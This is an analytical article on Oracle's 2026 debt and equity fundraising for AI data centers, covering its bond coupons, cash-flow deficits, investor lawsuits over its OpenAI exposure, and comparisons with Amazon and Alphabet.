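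Oracle stayed within the cap when it used the full amount at once, and its cash position does not suggest an emergency. It had $36.4 billion at the end of August, and it had told investors in October that capex would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, so it would need most of the money soon. Using the full amount also makes the cap easy to check, because Oracle would exceed it by selling more shares to raise money before June 2030, or by selling bonds for anything except refinancing.

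Oracle has no allowance left under its cap for the next three and a half years. If its data centers cost more than planned or its customers pay late, it will have to find the money elsewhere or abandon the cap. Oracle expects suppliers to finance some equipment and customers to prepay or bring their own chips. It might also draw on its $10 billion credit line, since a bank loan is arguably not capital-market funding.

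As of early December, the November sale was Oracle's most recent large fundraising. The company had not yet published its results for the quarter ending 30 November, which will be the first to include the money from the sale.

### The "single, one-time" bond sale

In February, Oracle described its $25 billion of notes as a "single, one-time issuance" and said it did not expect to sell more bonds in calendar 2026. Oracle (2026) repeated this in March. In June it said it did not expect to issue additional "debt", a term that also covers bank loans. The November notes contradicted all three statements.

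By Oracle's own account, new business is a weak explanation for the November notes. Oracle had left itself room to change its plans if new business required more capital. New contracts raised its RPO from $523 billion in November 2025 to $664 billion in August 2026, but Oracle repeatedly told investors that they were not a reason to raise more money. In March it said that customers would prepay for most of the equipment or supply it themselves. In June it put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. In September it said that more than $30 billion of new contracts had "no incremental impact on its plans to raise capital".

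Neither Dina's report on the October announcement nor EconoTimes' report on the November pricing gives a reason from Oracle for dropping the June statement. The amounts suggest that Oracle changed its timing, not its estimate of what it needed. With the share program and the November sale, it had raised $40 billion in fiscal 2027, the same figure it had given in June, but it sold the debt at least two months earlier than it had led investors to expect. Oracle may have wanted to finish its fundraising in one step so that investors would stop waiting for the next sale. It may also have worried that borrowing would become more expensive.

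The distinction matters only somewhat to bond investors. Those who bought in February had been told to expect no new Oracle bonds until 2027, but Oracle sold more after nine months. The extra $10 billion was small next to the roughly $125 billion Oracle already owed, so the new supply probably did them limited harm. The more lasting damage may be that investors give less weight to Oracle's later statements of this kind, including the October cap.

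### What Oracle paid to borrow

Oracle's borrowing costs rose sharply between February and November. The two sales had five maturities in common, or nearly so.

| Year the notes fall due | February coupon | November coupon | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4.55% | 7.00% | 2.45 |
| 2031 | 4.95% | 7.45% | 2.50 |
| 2033 | 5.35% | 7.85% | 2.50 |
| 2036 (February), 2037 (November) | 5.70% | 8.00% | 2.30 |
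| 2046 | 6.55% | 8.65% | 2.10 |

In November Oracle paid a higher interest rate on three-year notes than the 6.85% it had paid on 40-year notes in February. Weighted by size, the average coupon on the November notes is 7.77%, compared with 5.82% on February's fixed-rate notes. That gap understates the change, because the February sale included $7.75 billion of 30-year and 40-year notes, which carry higher coupons than shorter ones. The November notes will cost Oracle $777 million a year in interest, 44% more than the about $539 million they would have cost at February's coupons for the same maturities.

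Higher Treasury yields could explain part of the increase, but the spread over Treasuries also widened. In February the banks first proposed a spread of about 200 basis points on the 20-year notes, according to Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL) announces USD-denominated eight-parter, according to Bloomberg*. In November they started at about 360 basis points for the same maturity, as the Chinese finance site 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026) reported. The opening spread was 160 basis points wider and the coupon rose by 210, so about three-quarters of the increase came from the spread. This estimate is rough because banks often cut the spread before final pricing, and they may have cut it by different amounts in the two sales.

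Oracle also borrowed for shorter periods in November. None of the notes it sold then ran longer than 20 years, while almost a third of the February notes ran for 30 or 40. Oracle may not have wanted to pay such high rates for decades, or buyers may not have wanted to lend for that long.

Investors who bought in February had lent at rates that now looked low. At a yield of 8.65%, their 6.55% 20-year notes would be worth about 80 cents on the dollar.

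The higher rates so far apply to only a small part of Oracle's debt, because nearly all its older notes have fixed coupons. Interest cost Oracle $1.43 billion in the quarter to August, and the November notes will add about $194 million a quarter, or 14%. The $10 billion of shares it sold on the same day will require much less cash, about $172 million a year at the current annual dividend of $2 per share, and Oracle can cut that dividend if it needs to.

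As Oracle refinances, it will gradually pay the new rates on more of its debt. At the end of May, it had $30.1 billion of borrowings due by May 2030. It repaid $4.2 billion over the summer, which leaves about $26 billion that it could replace with new bonds without breaking the October cap. Much of this debt dates from years when Oracle borrowed at lower rates. In April 2027, for instance, it must repay $2.25 billion of notes with a coupon of 2.80%. If it replaces them at the 7.00% it paid on its shortest notes in November, its interest bill will rise by about $95 million a year without raising any more money for data centers.

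## The company's case: the money builds what customers have already ordered

Oracle's executives defended the fundraising with much the same argument throughout 2026. They said customers had already signed contracts for the computing capacity, so Oracle was not guessing at demand, and its revenue was limited by how fast it could open data centers. Customers start paying soon after a site opens, but Oracle has to buy the chips first, so it needs outside money for a few years. On this view, free cash flow is negative because Oracle spends before it collects, not because the business is weak. Hilary Maxson, who became chief financial officer in April 2026, told analysts in June that "committed customer demand" was driving the investments, according to moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

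### Contracts before construction

Oracle's backlog and its infrastructure revenue both grew quickly in the year after it signed the giant contracts of summer 2025.

| Quarter ending | Fiscal year | RPO | Cloud infrastructure revenue in the quarter | Revenue growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2026 | $455 billion | $3.3 billion | 55% |
| February 2026 | 2026 | $553 billion | $4.9 billion | 84% |
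| May 2026 | 2026 | $638 billion | $5.8 billion | 93% |
| August 2026 | 2027 | $664 billion | $7.4 billion | 121% |

RPO falls as Oracle delivers what it has sold, so it rises only if Oracle signs new contracts faster than it fulfills old ones. It grew 46% over the year even as quarterly infrastructure revenue more than doubled.

In June, Maxson expected 12% of the backlog, or $76.6 billion, to become revenue in fiscal 2027 and another 34%, or $216.9 billion, in the following two years, according to Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*. Oracle was forecasting $90 billion of revenue for fiscal 2027, so it began the year with about 85% of that under contract. By September, it expected around half of the backlog to become revenue within three years, leaving some $330 billion for later.

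Oracle has also kept to its revenue plan so far. In September 2025, it projected OCI revenue of $18 billion in fiscal 2026, $32 billion in fiscal 2027 and $73 billion in fiscal 2028 (Oracle, 2025). OCI revenue was $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026 and $7.4 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, an annual rate of almost $30 billion. The plan will be harder to meet in fiscal 2028, when revenue has to more than double.

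### Capacity as the bottleneck

Oracle told investors in both March and September that demand for AI computing was growing "faster than supply". Its best evidence is the utilization of its GPUs, which Magouyrk put at 97.9% in the quarter to August, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He appears to have meant the share of GPUs that customers were renting.

Oracle has also found customers for its older chips. It wrote in a summary of its June earnings call that contracts with 59 customers, covering 35,000 GPUs, came up for renewal in the quarter to May. The 49% of customers who renewed accounted for 92% of the GPUs, and Oracle sold most of the remaining capacity to other customers in the same quarter. In the next quarter, it renewed or resold expiring capacity at prices 20% higher than before, although most of those GPUs were at least four years old.

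These figures are good evidence of a shortage in 2026, but weaker evidence about the contracts the fundraising pays for, because the renewing customers were small. They had about 600 GPUs each on average, while Oracle delivered 131,000 in a single quarter to its campus in Abilene, Texas. If one giant customer left, Oracle would have to find new customers for far more chips at once than it ever has before.

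### From delivery to revenue

Oracle delivered more than 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in fiscal 2026. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027 it delivered another 850 megawatts, containing more than 300,000 GPUs, which was almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. Magouyrk had told investors in June to expect more: close to one gigawatt, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2026.

At Abilene, Oracle came closer to its forecast. It had delivered 42% of the campus by the June call and planned to deliver another 35% within 90 days. By September it had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 75% of the capacity. Magouyrk said the customer now took only 24 hours to accept new systems, and that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra there.

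Oracle's results allow a rough check on how soon new capacity earns money. In the example Magouyrk gave investors in 2025, a gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a quarter. Oracle delivered about 0.3 gigawatts in the quarter to May and 0.85 in the quarter to August. If the capacity arrived evenly through each quarter and customers paid from the day they received it, infrastructure revenue should have risen by about $1.4 billion between the two quarters. It rose by $1.6 billion. The match is partly luck, since OCI's database business also grew and customers who supply their own chips pay less per gigawatt. But if new capacity took long to earn revenue, the rise would have been much smaller.

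Maxson said in September that each project generates strong cash flow soon after it reaches full capacity. At that point, she said, the project's free cash flow roughly equals its EBITDA after tax. This is plausible for a site whose chips Oracle has already bought, because the site needs little further capex until the chips wear out. Oracle's overall free cash flow stays negative as long as it spends more on new sites than the finished ones bring in.

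### How customers and suppliers share the bill

Oracle has also changed its contracts so that growth takes less of its own money. On the September call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked about new contracts that needed no extra capital spending. Magouyrk replied that the contracts did need capital spending but did not require "additional cash from Oracle". He described three arrangements. His one-gigawatt example, in which the customer pays $60 billion over six years and the equipment costs about $25 billion, shows how they differ.

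If the customer prepays for the equipment, Oracle receives $25 billion before it buys the chips and collects the other $35 billion over the six years. Oracle still owns the chips, so it reports the same capex as if it had used its own money. It also owes the customer computing capacity, which makes the prepayment somewhat like a debt.

If the customer brings its own chips, Oracle charges only for the building, power, network and operation. If Oracle still earned a 35% margin, with its remaining costs at $14 billion, the customer would pay it about $21.5 billion and its profit would be about $7.5 billion instead of $21 billion. Oracle says its margins on customer-funded contracts are at least as good as on its others, which can be true even when the profit in dollars is much smaller. In return, Oracle risks very little money on hardware.

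With vendor financing, the supplier lets Oracle pay for equipment gradually, as the customer's rent comes in. Oracle avoids a large upfront payment but still has to pay the supplier.

In March, Magouyrk said prepayments and customers' own hardware let Oracle keep expanding "without any negative cash flow" (Fortune, 2026). His claim can only have applied to the new contracts, since Oracle's free cash flow for fiscal 2026 was negative $23.7 billion.

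Oracle has described its $75 billion total for prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in two different ways. In its results, Oracle called it the hardware "portions" of its large AI contracts, which would mean customers are providing one and a half times as much as Oracle set out to raise in February. In the summary of the June call, the $75 billion is the value of the whole contracts. In that case, the hardware might be worth only about $31 billion, based on the proportions in Magouyrk's example.

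Customer funding applies to a small part of the backlog. Kirk Materne, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, put the share at about 12% in June. Oracle reported that most of its new AI contracts since December 2025 were on these terms, but it signed its largest ones earlier and seems to be financing the equipment for most of those itself.

### The fiscal 2027 budget

Customer funding makes a large difference to Oracle's spending forecast for fiscal 2027. In June, Maxson gave figures for both reported capex, which is the full price of what Oracle buys, and net cash outlay, which is what remains after customer prepayments and differences in the timing of payments. Maxson kept to both figures in September.

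| | Fiscal 2026, actual | Fiscal 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capex | $55.7 billion | $90 billion to $95 billion |
| Prepayments and timing | about $8 billion | $20 billion to $25 billion |
| Net cash outlay | $48 billion | about $70 billion |

Analysts had expected capex of $67.7 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Reuters. Oracle's forecast was either slightly above that or at least a third higher, depending on which figure the analysts were estimating. Reuters described the customers' money as repayments and did not say when Oracle would receive them, while Maxson described it as cash that Oracle collects before it spends, which is safer for Oracle.

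The net figure helps explain why Oracle wanted to raise $40 billion for the year. In fiscal 2026 its operations produced $32 billion, or about $24 billion without prepayments and timing effects. If they produced no more than that in fiscal 2027, a net outlay of $70 billion would leave a gap of $46 billion. Raising $40 billion would cover most of it, and Oracle also began the year with $31.3 billion in cash. Without the customers' contribution, the gap would be $66 billion to $71 billion. (Oracle's reported operating cash flow already includes prepayments, so subtracting the $70 billion from it would count them twice.)

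First-quarter spending fit this budget. Reported capex was $28.45 billion and the net outlay was $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The difference of about $10.5 billion was roughly half of what Oracle expected from prepayments and timing in the whole year. Oracle could spend another $52 billion of its own cash over the remaining three quarters, or a little over $17 billion a quarter, and stay within its limit.

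### When the borrowing is supposed to end

If the cash gap is only a matter of timing, it should eventually close. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in late fiscal 2028 and exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when the company would begin to pay for its own growth, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026).

Maxson also said that Oracle's net debt would be less than 3.5 times its adjusted EBITDA by then, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). She said the $20 billion allowed under the October cap would be the last money Oracle needed in this round of investment. The forecast depends on Oracle adding seven gigawatts of capacity, which would take its total past ten gigawatts by the end of fiscal 2028.

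Several analysts accepted the main points of Oracle's argument. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, a well-known optimist about technology shares, wrote in February that the raise showed Oracle "doubling down on its AI efforts", Axios reported. He thought investors worried mainly about whether Oracle could build its data centers, rather than whether anyone wanted them. In June, experts told The Daily Upside that Oracle's growth justified the additional debt. Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank said on a call in September that he expected Oracle to remain among "a small handful of market leaders" in AI infrastructure. On the same call, John DiFucci of Guggenheim Securities, who has followed Oracle for almost three decades, called the company his "best idea".

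Support for the business did not always extend to its finances. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told Reuters in June that "the demand is real" but that the funding question was getting harder. The investment research firm Morningstar valued the shares at $207 that month, above the roughly $183 at which they traded after the results. But it rated the uncertainty around its estimate "Very High", according to Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*

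### What has to go right

Oracle's argument depends on its data centers opening on time. Four of its five largest sites had delivered no capacity by September 2026. In June Oracle expected the sites in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, to begin delivering capacity in the first half of calendar 2027, and those in Saline, Michigan, and Port Washington, Wisconsin, in the second half. By September investors were hearing rumours of delays in New Mexico, where Oracle still needed an air permit for its on-site fuel cells, and in Wisconsin, where it was still working out the power supply with local utilities.

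Magouyrk replied that construction at both sites was on track and that neither would affect the forecast for fiscal 2027. He said that large sites open in stages over many quarters, and that Oracle has backup options and does not assume every site will be on time. He said a plan that relied on perfect delivery would be "a bad plan". This is reassuring about fiscal 2027 but less so about the following year, when OCI's revenue is supposed to more than double. By Magouyrk's example, that increase of $41 billion would take about four gigawatts of additional capacity running all year. A six-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would postpone about $5 billion of revenue. Oracle would not owe rent on an unfinished building, but it would still owe interest on any money it had already borrowed for the site.

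Oracle also has to maintain its margins. Magouyrk said in June that Oracle offers a fixed price only when it knows its costs, and otherwise lets the price move with them. That should protect it from the rising cost of memory chips, as long as customers can afford the higher price.

Above all, the customers have to pay, and OpenAI's contract, reported at $300 billion, equals nearly half of the backlog. In March, Oracle told investors that some of the largest buyers of AI computing had recently "strengthened their financial positions quite substantially". Prepayment protects Oracle better, because it has the cash before it orders the chips. But by Materne's figure, about seven-eighths of the backlog in June involved neither prepayment nor customers supplying their own hardware.

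## The bondholders' case, and why shareholders disagreed

Bond investors could welcome the February plan without accepting all of Oracle's argument. Their interest payments would be the same however much the data centers earned, so they cared most about how much debt Oracle would add and how much shareholder money would back it. On Monday, 2 February 2026, they placed record orders for the new notes. Shareholders also seemed to like the plan that morning, but Oracle's shares ended the day lower.

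### Why lenders welcomed more debt

New debt usually hurts a company's existing lenders, because more creditors would share the same assets in a default. Oracle's plan still pleased its bondholders because they had feared, as TwentyFour Asset Management wrote, having to fund "the entire bill". Some had expected Oracle to sell $40 billion to $60 billion of bonds in 2026, but it announced about $25 billion and planned to raise about as much from shareholders, who would take losses before any bondholder did.

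To attract buyers, a company usually offers a slightly higher yield on a new bond than its existing bonds pay. In September 2025, Oracle's banks began by offering about 35 basis points extra on the new 10-year notes, by TwentyFour Asset Management's estimate. An investor who expects another large sale within months therefore has good reason to wait for it, and if many investors wait, the existing bonds lose value. Oracle gave investors less reason to wait by saying it expected to sell bonds only once in 2026.

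Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee, credit analysts at Bank of America, applied similar reasoning to the whole market. In a note quoted in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026), they described the key risk as "the lack of clarity on hyperscaler borrowing." They thought investors had already priced in up to $300 billion of new hyperscaler debt, so a new sale would push bond prices down only if it made investors expect an even larger total. The analysts expected later sales by other technology companies to help the market too, because investors can stop allowing for something worse once a company states how much it will sell and when.

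The argument is reasonable, but Oracle could clear up only a small part of the uncertainty. Its $25 billion was about 8% of the $300 billion, or 13% of the roughly $190 billion that TwentyFour cited from a Bank of America survey. IFR reported that in the same week, Alphabet, Google's parent, said its capex could reach $185 billion in 2026, and Amazon announced $200 billion. Bank of America also helped manage the sale and so had an interest in it, although banks are supposed to keep their research separate from that business.

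Tom Murphy, head of investment-grade credit at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle Investments, also approved of the plan but thought the relief would be temporary. He told IFR that it gave Oracle "a runway for the year", after which investors would again have to estimate how much money the company needed and how raising it would affect the balance sheet. His timeline proved slightly optimistic, because Oracle sold more notes in November, at much higher rates.

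### How to read $129 billion of orders

TwentyFour put peak orders for the February notes at around $129 billion, a little above the $126 billion that The Star reported. Either figure exceeds the $125 billion record that Meta set in October 2025. The record before that was $120 billion, for a 2018 sale by the healthcare company CVS Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025).

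An order book lists how much each investor offers to buy. On the day of a sale, the banks first announce a spread at which the company might sell. Investors reply with the amount they want, and often with the lowest spread they would accept. If orders far exceed the amount on sale, the banks lower the spread, and some investors cut or cancel their orders. They can do this until the banks set the final terms. The banks then decide how much each remaining investor gets.

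Because investors expect to get less than they ask for, they often ask for more than they want. Suppose a fund wants $20 million of notes and expects to receive a fifth of its order. It orders $100 million. If every fund does the same, a $25 billion sale attracts $125 billion of orders, even though the funds together want only $25 billion. Real demand for Oracle's notes was probably higher than that, since the banks cut the spread and still sold everything. But the peak figure can't show how much higher, and it may include orders that investors withdrew when the spread fell. (Funds have some reason for restraint, because a fund that orders too much may get more than it wants if others drop out.)

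| Bond sale | Peak orders | Amount sold | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS Health, 2018 | $120 billion | $40 billion | $3.00 |
| Oracle, September 2025 | about $88 billion | $18 billion | $4.90 |
| Meta, October 2025 | $125 billion | $30 billion | $4.20 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | about $129 billion | $25 billion | $5.20 |

Oracle drew more orders per dollar than Meta in both of its sales, although rating agencies grade Meta's debt several steps higher. Part of the reason is that Oracle's new 10-year notes paid 145 basis points more than Treasuries, when an index of American companies rated BBB paid about 95 more. A buyer could think Oracle riskier than other BBB borrowers and still want the notes if the extra half a percentage point seemed enough. As a rough guide, if holders recovered 40% of their money in a default, a spread of 145 basis points would cover expected losses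 from a default risk of about 2.4% a year.

The September sale is the best evidence that a large order book is a poor measure of a borrower's credit. Investors ordered almost five times as many notes as Oracle sold, and within about four months the spreads on those notes had widened by 60 to 80 basis points. Demand from lenders was also limited in February. IFR reported that banks were struggling to resell the $38 billion of loans for the data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, where lenders depend on Oracle's rent for repayment.

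### Bond prices in the first week

The banks cut the spread by roughly 30 basis points across the eight parts of the sale, which implies they first proposed about 175 basis points on the 10-year notes. Oracle's existing 10-year bonds had traded at about that level before the announcement. Spreads on the existing bonds then narrowed by around 30 basis points too, which TwentyFour called a rare move for such a large and frequent borrower. If Treasury yields stay the same, that raises the price of a 10-year bond by a little over 2%. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default also fell.

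By comparison, the Bank of America analysts noted that spreads on Meta's bonds had narrowed by only about three basis points, worth roughly 0.2% of the price of a 10-year bond. This fits the analysts' view that Oracle's plan helped other technology companies, but the effect was small. Mark Clegg, a senior trader at Allspring Global Investments, was more enthusiastic, saying in a Bloomberg report that The Star republished that the sale "could be the all-clear" for taking risk in investment-grade corporate bonds.

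TwentyFour took the rally as proof that the bonds had weakened since September because of uncertainty about future bond sales, rather than doubts about Oracle's business. The evidence only partly supports this. The announcement reversed at most half of the 60 to 80 basis points by which spreads had widened. Some of that recovery must also have come from the planned equity and the rating agencies' decisions to affirm their ratings, both of which eased worries about default. The rest of the widening remained even after Oracle had said how much it would sell, so it may reflect investors' doubts about OpenAI's ability to pay, which was CreditSights' explanation.

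IFR reported that all six parts of the September note sale rose in price during the week's rally, but investors still had paper losses of more than $1 billion, or over 5% of what they had lent.

Buyers of the new notes also had less to gain than the initial terms suggested. Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the spread on the 40-year notes could narrow over time by 50 basis points from the proposed 225. The banks cut the spread by 30 basis points before the sale closed, so most of that gain went to Oracle as a lower interest rate.

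### The shares on 2 February

Oracle's shares rose about 2% on Monday morning, to around $168, from Friday's close of $164.58. Oracle then responded on X to the weekend's reports that Nvidia might not invest $100 billion in OpenAI. It wrote that the Nvidia deal had "zero impact on our financial relationship with OpenAI" and that it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments.

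Oracle's shares began to fall within minutes of the post and closed at $160.06, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds*. They were down 4.7% from about $168, which cut Oracle's market value by some $23 billion. Alex Kolicich, a venture capitalist, called the post "literally bank-run language". A bank that assures depositors their money is safe can make them wonder why it needed to. The post contained no new figures, but it reminded investors that Oracle's largest customer would need outside funding to pay its bills.

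It is unclear how much of the fall the post caused. Lichtenberg and Roytburg wrote that the post went out at noon and that the shares reversed immediately. But The Star reported that Oracle's bonds and shares both gained for most of the session. New York trading runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so shares that turned at noon would have been higher for well under half the day. Either the shares fell more slowly than the first account suggests, or the post went out at noon in another time zone. A later, slower fall would be more likely to have had other causes as well.

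Dilution was probably not the main cause. Oracle had announced the share sales on Sunday evening, so investors already knew about the dilution when they bid the shares up early on Monday. The preferred stock may still have added some selling pressure if the convertible-arbitrage funds that bought it sold common shares on Monday as a hedge.

A shift in value from shareholders to lenders also explains little of the fall. New equity makes existing debt safer, partly at shareholders' expense. Oracle had roughly $95 billion of existing bonds. If their prices rose by 8% for each percentage point that yields fell, a drop of 30 basis points was worth about $2.3 billion to bondholders. Shareholders lost about $13 billion between Friday's close and Monday's. Even if all of the bondholders' gain came from shareholders, it would account for less than a fifth of that loss.

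Worry about OpenAI is the most likely explanation. Asianet Newsable reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% that day, almost exactly as much as Oracle's, though Nvidia had announced no share sale. The week before, Microsoft had lost $360 billion of market value, which Roytburg linked partly to its disclosure that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. So investors were already selling companies that depended on OpenAI. On Monday morning, relief about Oracle's financing may have outweighed this worry until the post drew attention back to OpenAI.

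Shareholders also had more reason than bondholders to worry. If OpenAI bought only half the computing it had promised to buy, Oracle might still pay its interest, but it would lose much of the growth that investors had priced into its shares. Bondholders would be in serious trouble only if the shortfall also hurt the rest of the company.

The shares fell further on Tuesday and closed as low as $136.48 later that week, 17% below the previous Friday's close. The causes of this larger fall are harder to separate because Alphabet and Amazon also announced their spending plans that week.

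### The lawsuit over the September notes

A judge has allowed investors to continue the proposed class action they filed against Oracle in January over its September 2025 notes. The defendants are Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its chief accounting officer Maria Smith, Safra Catz and 16 banks that underwrote the sale.

The investors make two main complaints. They say Oracle warned in its offering documents only that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future", when it was already arranging the $38 billion of loans for the data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. They also say Oracle hid its "heavy dependence" on OpenAI in those documents. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports their claim that about $300 billion of the $455.3 billion backlog came from OpenAI, while Oracle credited the increase only to "certain significant cloud contracts".

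The bondholders are suing under the Securities Act of 1933, which generally requires them to show that the offering documents contained an important false statement or omission. They do not have to prove that Oracle meant to deceive anyone. The banks and executives can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care, a defense that is not available to Oracle as the issuer of the notes.

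Oracle has said little in public about the case, declining to comment when the investors sued. It asked the court to dismiss the suit, but on 2 December 2026 Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court, refused. He found it plausible that Oracle had misled investors about its overall credit standing and the value of the notes, according to 中财网's *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026). Ehsan reported that he wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" about the source of its backlog. The claims can now proceed, but the court has not decided whether they are true.

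Oracle still has several plausible defenses. The press had reported the $300 billion contract two weeks before the sale, and TwentyFour discussed it in its commentary on the September notes, so at least some professional investors knew about OpenAI. Many investors also expected Oracle to borrow more. The bondholders can reply that a press report does not replace disclosure by the company, and that generally expecting more borrowing is different from knowing a large deal is already under way.

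Oracle can also argue that the loans are not its own debt, because they finance sites that a developer, Vantage Data Centers, is building for Oracle to occupy. The investors will probably answer that Oracle's rent supports the loans and that its notes lost value after news of the loans emerged. Oracle could reduce any damages by proving that something else caused the losses, such as heavy borrowing by other hyperscalers.

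The next stage is discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents. Ehsan thought this could make details of the OpenAI contract public. Oracle has never said in dollars how much of its backlog comes from OpenAI. The market showed little reaction to the ruling, and Oracle's shares closed 1.9% lower, at $107.18.

Buyers of the February notes have brought a separate case. On 1 July a pension fund for police and firefighters in Sterling Heights, Michigan, sued Oracle in a Tennessee state court over the $25 billion sale, according to The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky the OpenAI deal was* (2026). The fund says that OpenAI had missed its revenue and user targets, and that OpenAI's finance chief had privately doubted whether the company could pay for all the computing it had ordered. It accuses Oracle of knowing this and leaving it out of the offering documents. If the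 fund can prove that, Oracle's post on X will look worse, because the company declared its confidence in OpenAI on the same day it sold the notes. Oracle declined to comment.

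## The sceptics' case: a hyperscaler without a hyperscaler's cash flow

The sceptics' main argument against the raise is that Oracle is spending like Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta without the established businesses that pay for much of their building. In October 2026, Reuters gave this as one of two reasons why Oracle had become a focus of investors' worries about the cost of AI, along with its reliance on OpenAI. The argument needs only the accounts that Oracle publishes every quarter, and doesn't depend on the accusation, made by investors suing the company, that it hid facts.

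Any company that builds AI data centers may be overestimating demand. If Alphabet is wrong, its advertising income can cover the losses until demand catches up. Oracle would have to raise new money just when lenders and shareholders were least willing to provide it. Its plan could fail even if demand later caught up, because the company might run out of affordable funding first.

Oracle's older businesses are profitable but small relative to its building plans. In fiscal 2026, revenue from everything except OCI rose 4% to $49.3 billion. Capex was $55.7 billion, so those businesses could not have covered it even if they had no operating costs.

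### Two years of cash flow

Oracle's free cash flow was comfortably positive as recently as 2024. The table uses figures Oracle published in June and September 2026. Each row covers four quarters to remove seasonal swings.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $19.1 billion | $7.9 billion | $11.3 billion |
| May 2025 (fiscal 2025) | $20.8 billion | $21.2 billion | −$0.4 billion |
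| November 2025 | $22.3 billion | $35.5 billion | −$13.2 billion |
| February 2026 | $23.5 billion | $48.3 billion | −$24.7 billion |
| May 2026 (fiscal 2026) | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | −$23.7 billion |
| August 2026 | $46.9 billion | $75.7 billion | −$28.7 billion |

Oracle's yearly capex grew sixfold between August 2024 and February 2026, while its operating cash flow rose by less than 25%. Operating cash flow then doubled in six months, but about two-thirds of the increase came from customer prepayments for equipment.

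Oracle had net income of $17.1 billion in fiscal 2026 but still ran far short of cash. Some of its costs used no cash that year, including $7.6 billion of depreciation and $4.8 billion of employee stock awards, and customers prepaid $4.6 billion for equipment. After smaller adjustments, operations produced $32.0 billion in cash, well short of capex. Oracle also paid $5.8 billion in dividends, which brought the year's shortfall to $29.5 billion before it repaid any debt.

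Oracle's borrowing and the preferred stock more than covered this. Its cash rose by $20.5 billion over the year, so much of the money was still unspent when fiscal 2027 began.

In the twelve months to August 2026, Oracle's capex exceeded its revenue of $71.8 billion. Without the $16.0 billion that customers prepaid in the last two quarters of that period, its free cash flow deficit would have been $44.7 billion.

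Prepayments also hide how much cash flow worsened in the August quarter. Free cash flow improved from minus $11.5 billion in the quarter to February 2026 to minus $1.9 billion in the quarter to May, then fell to minus $5.4 billion in the quarter to August. Excluding prepayments, the last two figures would be minus $6.5 billion and minus $16.8 billion, making the August quarter the worst of the three. This calculation is somewhat harsh on Oracle, which might not have bought some of the chips without the prepayments. But the customers who prepaid will pay Oracle less once the capacity is running.

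### Amazon and Alphabet

When Oracle reported its results in September 2025, Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller noted that none of Oracle's competitors had gone cash flow negative in a quarter. A year later, two of the largest had negative free cash flow.

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026, according to Amazon (2026), to minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet's was negative in both the second and third quarters of calendar 2026, according to Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026).

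The table compares Oracle with Amazon over twelve months and with Alphabet over six. Amazon's capex is net of incentives and of money from equipment it sold.

| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as a share of operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, twelve months to August 2026 | $46.9 billion | $75.7 billion | 161% | −$28.7 billion |
| Amazon, twelve months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 125% | −$42.4 billion |
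| Oracle, six months to August 2026 | $37.7 billion | $45.0 billion | 119% | −$7.3 billion |
| Alphabet, six months to September 2026 | $81.4 billion | $96.3 billion | 118% | −$15.0 billion |

Over the six months, Oracle's ratio of capex to operating cash flow looks almost the same as Alphabet's, mostly because of Oracle's prepayments. Without them, Oracle's capex would have been just over twice its operating cash flow.

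Over twelve months, Amazon could have broken even by cutting its capex by a fifth, while Oracle would have had to cut by 38%. Oracle would also find such a cut difficult, because it needs most of the equipment to fulfill contracts it has already signed.

Alphabet's deficit will probably grow. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported record capex of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter. To meet its plan for calendar 2026, Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If its operations produced the same cash as in the third quarter, its free cash flow would be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion, a deficit of the size Oracle ran over a whole year.

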